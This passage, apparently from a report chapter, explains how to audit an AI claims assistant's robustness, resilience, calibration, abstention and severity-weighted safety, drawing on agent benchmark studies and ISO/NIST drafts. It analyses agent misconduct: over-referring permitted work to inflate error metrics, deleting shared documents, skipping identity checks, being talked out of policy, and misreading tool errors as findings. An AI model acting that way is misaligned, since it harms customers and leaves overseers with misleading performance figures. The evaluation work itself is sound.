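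Older software definitions instead emphasize how a system handles abnormal conditions. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) quotes Bertrand Meyer's textbook, which defines robustness as the ability "to react appropriately to abnormal conditions". *Robustness (glossary)*, in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, cites a 2010 standard that defines it as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

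These definitions can lead to different verdicts from the newer ones. Suppose the assistant receives corrupted files and refers them all to a handler. Meyer would probably call that an appropriate reaction, but the share of claims the assistant decides correctly would fall. Another assistant might decide 60 per cent of claims correctly whether the photographs are sharp or blurred. It maintains its level of performance, but it doesn't function correctly in either case. An audit criterion for robustness should therefore state what the assistant must do under each change and how far its performance may fall.

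### Reliability, resilience and security

Scaramuzza also quotes Steve McConnell's definition of reliability, which concerns performance "under stated conditions". A reliability figure is a failure rate under those conditions, while a robustness figure compares performance under two sets of conditions. The table gives a made-up result for each of the four properties.

| Property | What the auditor measures | Example for the claims assistant |
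|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Failures per use under the agreed conditions | 1 failure per 100 claims |
| Robustness | Change in performance when conditions change | 3 failures per 100 claims with blurred photographs, compared with 1 with sharp ones |
| Resilience | Function during a disturbance, and time until normal service | No wrong proposals while the database is down; normal service after 10 minutes |
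| Security | Resistance to deliberate attacks, and protection of data | No success in 200 attempts to open another customer's file |

The same test can serve two rows. If the agreed conditions include blurred photographs, the failures on those photographs also count against reliability.

Sources disagree on how to classify deliberate attacks, as they do in the attribute lists. The ISO/IEC draft counts resistance to attacks as robustness, while Rabanser and colleagues test only natural variation and accidental faults. Either way, an auditor should report attacks separately, because an attacker searches for a change that makes the system fail. An assistant that copes with 1,000 randomly blurred photographs may still fail on one that someone has altered to fool it.

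### How a perturbation test works

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a system's inputs or surroundings. The test compares performance with and without it.

The auditor begins by choosing which changes to test. One way is to divide the operating conditions into parts. The ISO/IEC draft, for example, divides a self-driving car's surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions. The other way is to start from failures in real use. For the claims assistant, the auditor might look through old claims that went wrong and find blurred photographs, missing pages and estimates with dates in American order. The draft calls for describing each change, including its intensity, and setting a pass threshold before the test.

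The auditor then confirms that each change leaves the right answer the same. A little blur doesn't change what the insurer owes, but heavy blur can make €1,200 look like €7,200 or make the figure unreadable. The system should then refer the claim, and an unchanged proposal would be a failure. Two handlers can check whether the right answer has changed by assessing the changed files without seeing the originals.

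Rewordings used to test robustness need checking because they can change a task's meaning or difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite each task as a hurried user might type it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and Paris, so the answer is the same but the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. The researchers' software removed rewordings shorter than ten characters, but a length filter can't detect either kind of change.

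Next, the auditor keeps everything else the same and runs the original and changed versions several times each, because results vary even without a change. The draft requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. An assistant might cope with a blurred photograph or a slow database but not with both at once.

Finally, if the right answers are known, the auditor compares the assistant's accuracy on the two versions of each file. If they aren't, the auditor can count how often the output changes between them. This takes less work but measures only stability, and an assistant that proposed €1,000 for every claim would be perfectly stable. The auditor should therefore include some changes that ought to affect the answer, such as doubling the area of damaged floor, and check that the proposal rises.

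### The ratio of changed to baseline accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues summarise each comparison as a ratio with a maximum of 1:

R = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

They calculate it for three kinds of change. In the fault test, the software around the agent makes some tool calls fail, mostly through timeouts, server errors, rate limits and refused connections. In the interface test, the tools return the same information in a different form. For example, a departure time of 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber". The third test uses the reworded instructions.

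Robustness scores for faults and interface changes were close to 1 for most models on τ-bench and high on GAIA. Models differed much more in how well they handled rewording. Most leading models lost little accuracy from it on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute this difference, and the difference in consistency, to τ-bench's smaller set of valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. They found no clear relationship between task difficulty and robustness.

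They call it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but not with rewording. Part of the explanation may be that the fault test was mild. The software triggered a fault with a probability of 0.2 per call. According to the paper's pseudocode, however, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The probability that a fault reached the agent was therefore

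0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 1 call in 48. An agent that made ten calls per task would meet no fault at all on about 81 per cent of tasks. It would score about 0.81 even if every fault it met made it fail. Incomplete or empty data, which an agent could easily mistake for a real answer, made up only 7 per cent of the faults, or about 1 call in 680.

The interface test was limited too. It used medium-intensity changes, although the researchers had also defined a severe level with abbreviated field names and rearranged data. They acknowledge that they didn't test new versions of a tool, reorganised databases or changing document layouts. A high score is therefore evidence that a system can handle moderate changes of format, but the insurer would need a separate test before moving its policies to a new database.

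The cap at 1 also gives a perfect score to an agent whose accuracy rises from 70 to 77 per cent after rewording, although its results depend on the wording. If a change has no real effect, chance will sometimes raise the measured accuracy and sometimes lower it. Because the cap discards only the gains, the average score comes out slightly below 1.

### Two falls with the same ratio

Suppose an auditor tests a strong and a weak assistant with blurred photographs.

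| Measure | Strong assistant | Weak assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with sharp photographs | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy with blurred photographs | 81% | 54% |
| Ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fall in percentage points | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, sharp | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, blurred | 190 | 460 |

Blur nearly doubles the strong assistant's wrong decisions but adds only 15 per cent to the weak one's, even though the ratio makes them look equally robust. An insurer that had hired only enough handlers to correct 100 mistakes per 1,000 claims would then have too few. The strong assistant is still the better purchase, since it makes fewer than half as many mistakes on blurred photographs as the weak one.

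The ISO/IEC draft uses the fall in performance instead of the ratio. With a threshold of 7 points, the weak assistant would pass and the strong one would fail. This rule always favours weak systems, because an assistant that is right 5 per cent of the time can't fall by more than 5 points. An audit criterion should therefore also set a minimum accuracy under the changed conditions, such as 80 per cent with blurred photographs, which only the strong assistant would meet.

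Besides the ratio, the auditor should report both accuracy figures, the number of claims and runs, and the statistical uncertainty. With separate samples of 100 claims for each condition, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1 to 19 points, so blur may have no effect. With 1,000 claims in each sample, the interval is about 6 to 12 points.

The auditor should also report how many individual claims changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If ten claims changed in each direction, accuracy would stay the same and the ratio would be 1, but twenty customers would have received a different decision with the blur. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which the auditor can measure by repeating the claims without the blur and counting how many decisions change.

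### Proving robustness

A perturbation test covers only the changes the auditor tries, while formal verification uses mathematics to cover every change within a stated limit. The first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks gives an overview of both approaches (ISO/IEC, 2021), and the second part deals with formal methods. ISO/IEC lists the third part, on statistical methods, as still under development.

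In the second part, ISO/IEC (2023) describes three steps. The developer writes an exact mathematical model of the network, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a method that checks whether the model meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

Suppose the claims assistant includes a small neural network that decides whether a photograph shows water damage. A simple limit on changes is that the brightness of each pixel may change by at most ε. If x is the original photograph and x′ a changed one, the requirement is that the network gives the same label to x and to every x′ for which

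|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each pixel can take up to five values. A photograph of 10,000 pixels then has up to 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ permitted versions, which is far too many to test one by one.

An artificially small case shows how a proof can cover them all. Suppose a photograph has only two pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the network calculates the score

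s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5

The classifier reports water damage if its score s is positive. For a photograph with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 1.2. If each input can change by at most ε = 0.1, the score is lowest when x₁ falls to 0.7 and x₂ rises to 0.4. That score is 0.7, which is still positive, so no permitted change can alter the label. If ε is 0.3, x₁ can fall to 0.5 and x₂ can rise to 0.6. This gives a score of −0.3, which changes the label and is therefore a counterexample. The label cannot change for any ε below 0.24.

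ISO/IEC calls a robustness property local when it applies to one input, such as a requirement that a network still label a particular picture of a car as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Proving this for one picture doesn't guarantee it for others. A global property holds for all valid inputs, but it is harder to state for images because no simple rule separates valid photographs from other arrangements of pixels. ISO/IEC considers global properties easier to state for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a meaning and a known range.

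The proof also shows that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network mistakes an old stain for a burst pipe, a proof may show only that it makes the same mistake on every similar photograph. The proof does cover deliberate attacks as well as accidental changes, provided the attacker stays within the limit.

The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit can be in either state, so 30 units have more than a billion combinations, and an exact method may have to rule out many of them. Faster methods calculate a rough range for each unit. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and if the final range includes both labels, the result is inconclusive.

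ISO/IEC acknowledges problems of scale but holds that formal methods apply to all types of neural networks. The insurer could reasonably ask for a proof about a small image classifier with a tight limit on pixel changes. It could not realistically require a proof for the whole claims assistant, because the assistant's language model is far larger and the proof would also need a model of the database and tools. A limit on pixel values also cannot describe the different ways a customer might word the same claim. The draft on statistical methods warns that different arithmetic can affect robustness, so even a small network may need a new check after a move to other hardware.

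For larger systems, the auditor can estimate how likely random changes to an input are to cause a failure. If the system gives the same label to 3,000 randomly altered versions of a photograph, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such versions would change the label. The draft notes that statistical methods can cover a wider range of inputs but can't give the guarantee of a formal proof.

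### What resilience includes

Definitions of resilience differ on whether a system must keep working during a disturbance or only recover from it. The TAID Working Group's definition and metric cover only recovery. NIST's definition also covers maintaining functions during the disturbance. ISO/IEC 9837 (2026), a standard on systems resilience, covers avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity.

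Suppose the policy database crashes. One assistant switches to a backup copy and keeps working, while another stops and recovers in two minutes. Most insurers would prefer the first, but only the second has a recovery time to measure. An auditor who used only the working group's metric would give the first no credit for avoiding the interruption.

If the assistant has no backup, it responds to the crash in three stages, starting with detecting the problem. A draft of the resilience standard (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines error recovery as "automatic detection, control, and correction", so recovery can't start until the fault has been detected.

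The assistant then has to degrade gracefully, which the draft defines as moving to an acceptable state after damage. It might stop proposing payments but still accept claims and send each one to a handler. The draft notes that a system's requirements under adversity can differ from its normal ones. The insurer could therefore require that, while the database is down, the assistant proposes nothing and every claim reaches a handler within ten minutes. The auditor can test this by disconnecting a copy of the database and watching what happens.

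Recovery can itself cause damage. If the connection fails just after the assistant has submitted a proposal, a retry may submit it again, and the customer may be paid twice unless a handler notices. The auditor should therefore check the records after the system restarts, as well as how long the restart took.

### Recovery time and availability

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time a system works before it fails. Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the system works again. Together they give availability, the share of time for which the system is usable:

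availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Suppose the assistant has four outages in a 30-day month of 720 hours. They last 15 minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, or 6 hours in total. The MTTR is 1.5 hours. The assistant works for the other 714 hours, so the MTTF is 178.5 hours, and availability is 178.5/180, or about 99.2 per cent.

The mean describes none of these outages well, since three lasted half an hour or less and one lasted 5 hours. The insurer should also ask how long the longest outage lasted and whether the vendor measured outages from their start or from their detection. If the long outage began at night and nobody noticed for 4 hours, a vendor that measured from detection would report an MTTR of 30 minutes and an availability of 99.7 per cent.

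Availability also weights every hour equally. An outage at three in the morning may affect nobody, while one after a hard frost may affect hundreds of customers with burst pipes. The share of claims that arrive during an outage is probably more useful to the insurer.

Rabanser and colleagues leave availability out of their study because it depends more on the servers that run a model than on the agent's behaviour. That makes sense for comparing models, but the insurer is buying a service that depends on both the model and the servers, so its audit has to cover both.

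### Wrong answers that nobody notices

All these figures cover only detected outages, so they miss wrong answers from a system that is running normally. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research agent that treats an error from its search tool as a finding that no results exist. Similarly, the claims assistant might fail to reach the policy database, conclude that the customer has no cover, and propose a refusal. The logs would show a completed claim and no outage, so there would be no recovery time to measure.

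Suppose this goes on for 72 hours during the month in the example, outside any outage. Measured availability is still 99.2 per cent. If the insurer counted the assistant as unusable for those 72 hours, availability would be 642/720, or about 89.2 per cent.

An auditor can find such failures before release by injecting faults into claims with known answers and sorting the results into three groups. In a test of 200 claims, the assistant might decide 150 correctly after a retry, refer 40 to a handler and wrongly refuse 10. The 40 referrals take up some of the insurer's staff time, but the 10 refusals are failures that a server uptime monitor would not record. The test should include many empty, incomplete and outdated responses, because these come without an error message.

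In daily use, the insurer has to look for wrong answers directly, for instance by having handlers reassess a random sample of claims each day without seeing the proposals. It can then measure the time from the first wrong answer to its discovery and add that to the recovery time. If a fault affects 1 claim in 50 and the handlers reassess 20 claims a day, each day's sample has about a 33 per cent chance of including an affected claim, and the handlers would take about three days on average to find one.

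## Predictable failures and the severity of failures

Suppose two claims assistants each process 1,000 claims and get 50 wrong. The first gives low confidence scores to 100 claims, including 45 of its 50 mistakes, so handlers can catch most of the mistakes by checking those 100 claims closely. The second gives every claim a confidence score of 95 per cent, so handlers would have to check about 900 claims picked at random to catch 45 of its mistakes. Both assistants have the same failure rate, but the insurer can rely on the first with far less work.

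A failure rate does not measure how predictable or severe a system's failures are. Predictability is the degree to which the system's stated confidence shows when it will succeed or fail, and severity is how much harm a failure does. For example, an assistant that proposes €60 too little on 50 claims does much less damage than one that wrongly refuses 50.

### Measuring stated confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

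Suppose an assistant decides ten claims and gets seven right.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the claims into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of claims:

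ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b and N is the total. The result for the ten claims is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. A perfect result would be 0.

To measure discrimination, the auditor pairs each of the seven correct decisions with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The correct decision had the higher confidence in 15 pairs, and the other six are ties at 60 per cent. If a tie counts as half, as is usual, discrimination is 18/21, or about 0.86. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula counts ties as zero, which gives 15/21, or about 0.71. Ties are probably common when confidence is given in round numbers, so auditors should report how they count them.

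The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the ten claims it is (5 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36)/10 = 0.145. Lower is better.

Now suppose that another assistant also gets seven of the ten claims right but states 70 per cent confidence on all of them.

| Measure | States 90% or 60% | Always states 70% | Best possible |
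|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination (ties count half) | 0.86 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.21 | 0 |

The second assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figure doesn't help a handler identify the three wrong claims. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in some of its datasets, where a model's confidence was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions.

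The Brier score favours the first assistant because it rewards both properties. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) describes a standard way to split the score into three parts: a penalty for poor calibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a base amount that depends only on accuracy. For the first assistant, this gives 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.145. For the second, the penalty and reward are both zero, so its score is the base amount of 0.21.

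ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the auditor put all ten of the first assistant's claims in one bin, the average confidence would be 75 per cent and the accuracy 70 per cent, so the ECE would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method ranks best. An audit criterion should therefore specify the bins before the test.

### What tests of agents have found

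After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They chose this method because people using commercial models through ordinary interfaces can't see the models' internal signals.

They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's simulated customers may give an agent clues about whether it has succeeded, whereas difficulties on the open web are harder to anticipate. They warn that a well-calibrated model that can't flag its own likely failures gives users a false sense of reliability.

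The absolute levels look rather different from these trends. All the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, although newer Claude models were somewhat better. For most agents, skipping the τ-bench tasks on which they were least confident raised accuracy no more than skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained, and their gains were modest. Most agents gained something on GAIA, where discrimination had not improved over time. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, chance could also account for some of the differences. In a test with 62 successes and 16 failures, for example, an uninformative confidence signal could easily have a discrimination score anywhere from 0.34 to 0.66.

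The study's overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so it partly reflects accuracy. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time and always states 95 per cent confidence would score about 0.95, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent would score 0.76. In both cases, the stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An agent that always stated 50 per cent would score 0.75, whatever its accuracy. The lowest-scoring agent on Princeton's tracker scored 0.43, so it would have done much better by always stating 50 per cent.

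Other researchers have found the opposite combination, with useful rankings but poor calibration. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body. The models were generally overconfident about their own performance, but discrimination ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concluded that agents' confidence was useful for ranking but not as a probability. This combination is easier to repair. If the proposals that an assistant gives 90 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, the vendor can display 70 instead of 90. This leaves the order of the proposals unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination.

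### Confidence before a task is finished

A confidence rating at the end of a task comes too late if the agent has already paid the wrong customer. Earlier ratings seem to be less well calibrated. In tests of long tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' average confidence at the halfway point was 77 per cent, although only 31 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 at that point and still 0.34 at the end.

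An auditor can't reliably find the confidence for a whole task by multiplying the confidence figures for its steps. Suppose the claims assistant reads a repair estimate correctly 90 per cent of the time and finds the right policy clause 90 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, it gets both steps right on 81 per cent of claims. If they always occur together, it gets both right on 90 per cent, and if they never do, on 80 per cent. Lin and colleagues show that the range can be much wider when success rates are near one half. Two steps that each succeed half the time may both succeed on half of all tasks or on none. The auditor therefore has to compare confidence with the result of the whole task.

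In one set of experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The models' internal representations may provide a better signal. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several methods in nine combinations of model and task environment, and a method that used these representations had the best discrimination and Brier score in all nine. An insurer that buys access to a commercial model usually can't use such a method, but the vendor may be able to. The audit report should name the confidence signal it tested, since a poor result for one signal doesn't rule out a good result for another.

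### When declining counts as success

A system abstains when it declines to give an answer or hands the task to a person. The claims assistant abstains by referring a claim to a handler. Under the vendor's claim, a referral is correct if the file lacks necessary information and a failure if the file is complete. Other good reasons to decline include a storm damage claim that falls outside the operating conditions and a request that the policy forbids. Rabanser and colleagues specify in their safety test instructions that an agent is right to refuse to cancel a booking if the airline's policy doesn't allow it.

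A referral is harder to classify when the file is complete but the assistant would have got the claim wrong. The referral prevents a mistake, but the insurer bought the assistant to decide such claims, so it makes sense to count the referral as a failure of low severity. In a test, the auditor can make the assistant propose a decision anyway and find out how many of its referrals prevented mistakes.

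The rule for counting referrals can reverse a comparison between two versions of the assistant. Suppose both process the same 1,000 complete files.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct decisions | 950 | 396 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 4 |
| Errors among decided claims | 5% | 1% |
| Success rate if every referral counts as a success | 95% | 99.6% |
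| Failures under the vendor's definition | 50 | 604 |

Version B scores better in three rows (wrong decisions, errors among decided claims, and the success rate) only because it declines so often, leaving 600 claims for people to decide. The last row corrects for this but counts an unnecessary referral as no better than a wrongful refusal. It is clearer to report coverage, the share of claims the assistant decides, next to the error rate among those claims. The auditor should also compare the versions at equal coverage. Version A might get only 2 wrong among the 400 claims on which it is most confident, which would make it the better version even for a cautious insurer.

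How much the assistant should decline depends on costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer €200 on average and a referral costs €10 of a handler's time. If c is the probability that the assistant is right, a referral is cheaper when

(1 − c) × 200 > 10

which means when c is below 95 per cent. If handlers also get 1 per cent of referred claims wrong, each referral costs €12 on average and the threshold falls to 94 per cent. This rule requires good calibration, because an overconfident assistant would decide claims it ought to refer. If the insurer simply has enough staff to check 100 claims a day, it can take the 100 with the lowest confidence, and only discrimination matters.

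Lin and colleagues point out that comparing error rates with coverage leaves out the harm of stopping halfway through a task. For example, an assistant has already done some damage if it tells a customer that their claim has succeeded and then refers the claim to a handler.

### Severity and the risk score

Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that each complete 80 per cent of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. No sensible organisation would consider them interchangeable, even though their accuracy is the same.

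To capture the difference, the researchers look for violations of fixed constraints, such as a rule against exposing another customer's data. They weight severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high, and if a task has several violations, only the worst counts. Then

risk = P(violation) × average severity when a violation occurs

and the safety score is 1 minus the risk. Pan and colleagues use the same product as a simple measure. Suppose that every violation by system A has severity 0.5 and every violation by system B has severity 1.0.

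| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 2% | 1% |
| Average severity | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Risk | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of severity 0.5 or more | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of severity 1.0 | 0% | 1% |

The scores are equal, but over 10,000 tasks A would commit about 200 medium violations and B about 100 severe ones. If a medium violation were a wrong payment and a severe one were the disclosure of a customer's medical records, most insurers would probably prefer A.

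Rabanser and colleagues attribute the product to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), but that paper calls defining risk as probability times consequence "misleading". Kaplan and Garrick prefer "probability and consequence", because multiplication makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They propose listing what can go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do, then plotting, for each amount of damage, the probability of at least that much. The last two rows of the table are a small version of that curve, and they distinguish the two systems.

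The weights are another problem, because "high" is worse than "medium" but not necessarily twice as bad. If the insurer thought it ten times as bad, medium would have a weight of 0.1, and B would have five times the risk of A. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for evaluating AI systems, argues against turning ordered categories into numbers and averaging them, and suggests reporting the probability of reaching each level instead.

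Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in can hide rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 for each of consistency, robustness and predictability, and causes a catastrophe on 1 task in 100. Its safety score would be 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. They instead treat any deterioration in safety as a separate hard constraint. This stops a high safety score from raising the overall score, but the safety score is also an average, so it still looks excellent at 0.99. An audit criterion should therefore set a limit for each severity level, such as no more than 1 medium violation per 1,000 claims and 1 severe violation per 100,000.

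Pan and colleagues add that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. The average severity in a short test is therefore a poor guide to the risk. An agent that completed 78 independent runs without a severe violation could still commit one in nearly 4 per cent of runs.

### From failure to harm

A violation isn't the same as harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the real account holder. Nobody suffers, but an impostor could exploit the same shortcut. Srivastava separates the stages with a formula that has three factors:

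expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of that harm

Suppose the claims assistant proposes a wrong amount on 1 per cent of claims, handlers miss 10 per cent of those mistakes, and each missed mistake costs €500. The expected loss is €0.50 per claim. If the handlers grew tired and began to miss half the mistakes, the loss would rise to €2.50 per claim even though the assistant had not changed. The report should state whether its severity rating is based on the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred without the handlers.

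People may be worst at catching the most severe failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) compared how severe 23 categories of agent failure seemed with how easy people expected them to be to notice. The failures judged most severe were those expected to be hardest to notice. The study measured perceptions rather than actual harm, but it gives auditors a good reason to examine confidence on severe failures separately. An assistant could state low confidence on 45 small mistakes but high confidence on 5 disastrous ones, and its discrimination would still look good.

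### A language model as the judge

For τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent makes unauthorised changes, charges or refunds the wrong amount, skips identity checks, or lets a customer talk it out of following the airline's policy. An appendix adds a fifth constraint, on handling personal data. For GAIA, the constraints include giving accurate information and running code safely.

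Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for all models. The newest leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations had low or moderate severity.

These results rely on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model older than many of those it evaluated. It read the record of each run, judged which constraints the agent had violated, quoted evidence and rated the severity of errors. The researchers acknowledge that such a judge has reliability problems and plan to add human-validated measures. An auditor would have to estimate the judge's error rate before trusting its counts. A simpler check may be possible for the most common violation, since a program can often compare the refund in the database with the amount the policy allows.

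The judge's severity labels also differ from those in the harm metric. The judge rated errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example. In the harm metric, scores above 5.5 and up to 8 counted as medium, with a weight of 0.5. A data leak that the judge rated as high could therefore count as medium in the metric.

### Safe but unreliable, reliable but unsafe

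NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging station is safe but completely unreliable. A robot can also be reliable but dangerous, like Leveson's polluting chemical plant, if it is required to cross every road by the shortest route, whatever the traffic, and does so.

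Safety also depends more on the surroundings than reliability does. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping centre. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is less safe in the shopping centre. Similarly, the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion.

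Doing nothing isn't always safe. An emergency valve that never opens is both unreliable and unsafe, because its required function is to prevent harm. Safety rules can also conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is at a platform but must also open anywhere in an evacuation.

### Does safety belong in the definition of reliability?

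Rabanser et al. and Pan et al. both include safety as a dimension of reliability. Someone who asks whether an agent is reliable would surely want to know that it occasionally deletes a database. Rabanser et al. argue that industries with dangerous equipment tie reliability to the consequences of failure. Aviation, for example, aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but accepts more frequent minor failures. An agent can also complete its task in an unsafe way, which a success rate would miss.

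Leveson argues for separating reliability from safety. She considers high reliability "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because accidents often occur when every component works as its designers intended. She reports that almost every accident she has studied involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. If people treat a reliability figure as evidence of safety, they may stop looking for dangerous requirements. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues also separate the two in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, where both are attributes of a broader property called dependability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their framework overlaps with dependability, but they keep the word "reliability", partly because dependability also includes availability and ease of maintenance, which they don't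 measure.

Some of this disagreement is about what "safety" means. Rabanser and colleagues use the word narrowly, for how often an agent breaks stated constraints and how bad the results are. Leveson uses it to mean freedom from losses, including those that no stated constraint covers. A reliability audit can cover safety in the narrow sense, because breaking a constraint in the requirement is a failure and failures differ in severity. NIST similarly asks that reliability measurements consider that some failures cause greater harm.

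The harm an assistant could do even when it meets its requirement should be analyzed separately from its failures. A test of five constraints can't reveal a hazard that isn't among them. A combined score could also reward inactivity. On tasks that all require action, an agent that did nothing and always stated zero confidence would get perfect marks for outcome consistency, predictability and safety. A failure rate broken down by severity, with a separate analysis of the broader harm, would serve an insurer better than a combined score.

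## Turning an attribute into an audit test

An attribute such as accuracy or reliability becomes an audit test once someone decides how to measure it, how many cases to examine and which results count as a pass. The vendor has already defined the claims assistant's job, its operating conditions and what counts as a failure, and asserts that at most 1 insurance claim in 100 will involve a failure. To check this, an auditor still needs a sample, a decision rule and enough access to see what the assistant did.

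### The finished criterion

In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts on designing such tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to Pan and colleagues, the organisation states its objectives, constructs an evaluation for its setting, takes the measurements and questions the evidence. NIST opened the other draft, AI 800-2, for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. This draft is narrower and covers automated tests of language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists its stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting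 the results.

Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, recommends the TEVV-Athlon to managers who rely on checklists. Because the TEVV-Athlon is flexible, two companies could both complete one but test quite different things, so a reader needs to see the criterion itself. For the claims assistant, it might look like this.

| Part | Audit criterion |
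|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 insurance claim in 100 involves a failure |
| Failure | Any of the six events in the vendor's definition, such as a wrong refusal or an amount more than €50 from the handlers' figure; a missing log also counts |
| Operating conditions | Water-damage claims of up to €5,000, in English, through the web form; one named version of the assistant and its tools; no deliberate attacks |
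| Measure | Claims with at least one failure, divided by claims examined |
| Threshold | 1 per cent, shown with 95 per cent confidence |
| Sample | 1,049 claims that the auditor draws at random from the next 10,000, with one run each |
| Evidence | Complete logs; separate assessments by two handlers who haven't seen the proposal; a third handler if they disagree |
| Decision | Pass with 5 failures or fewer |
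| Limits | No finding on other kinds of damage, attacks, other versions or very rare failures |

The rule about missing logs removes the vendor's incentive to lose records. If the auditor dropped claims that had no log, the vendor would benefit from losing the logs for its worst ones.

The threshold suits an assistant whose proposals a handler confirms. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for assisting a person but unacceptable when acting on its own. If the insurer later wants the assistant to pay customers directly, it should first set a stricter threshold.

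The criterion also needs a version number. Pan and colleagues recommend tying every reported rate to a version of the measurement specification. If the insurer widened the €50 margin to €200, the failure rate would probably fall even if the assistant had not changed.

### How many claims to examine

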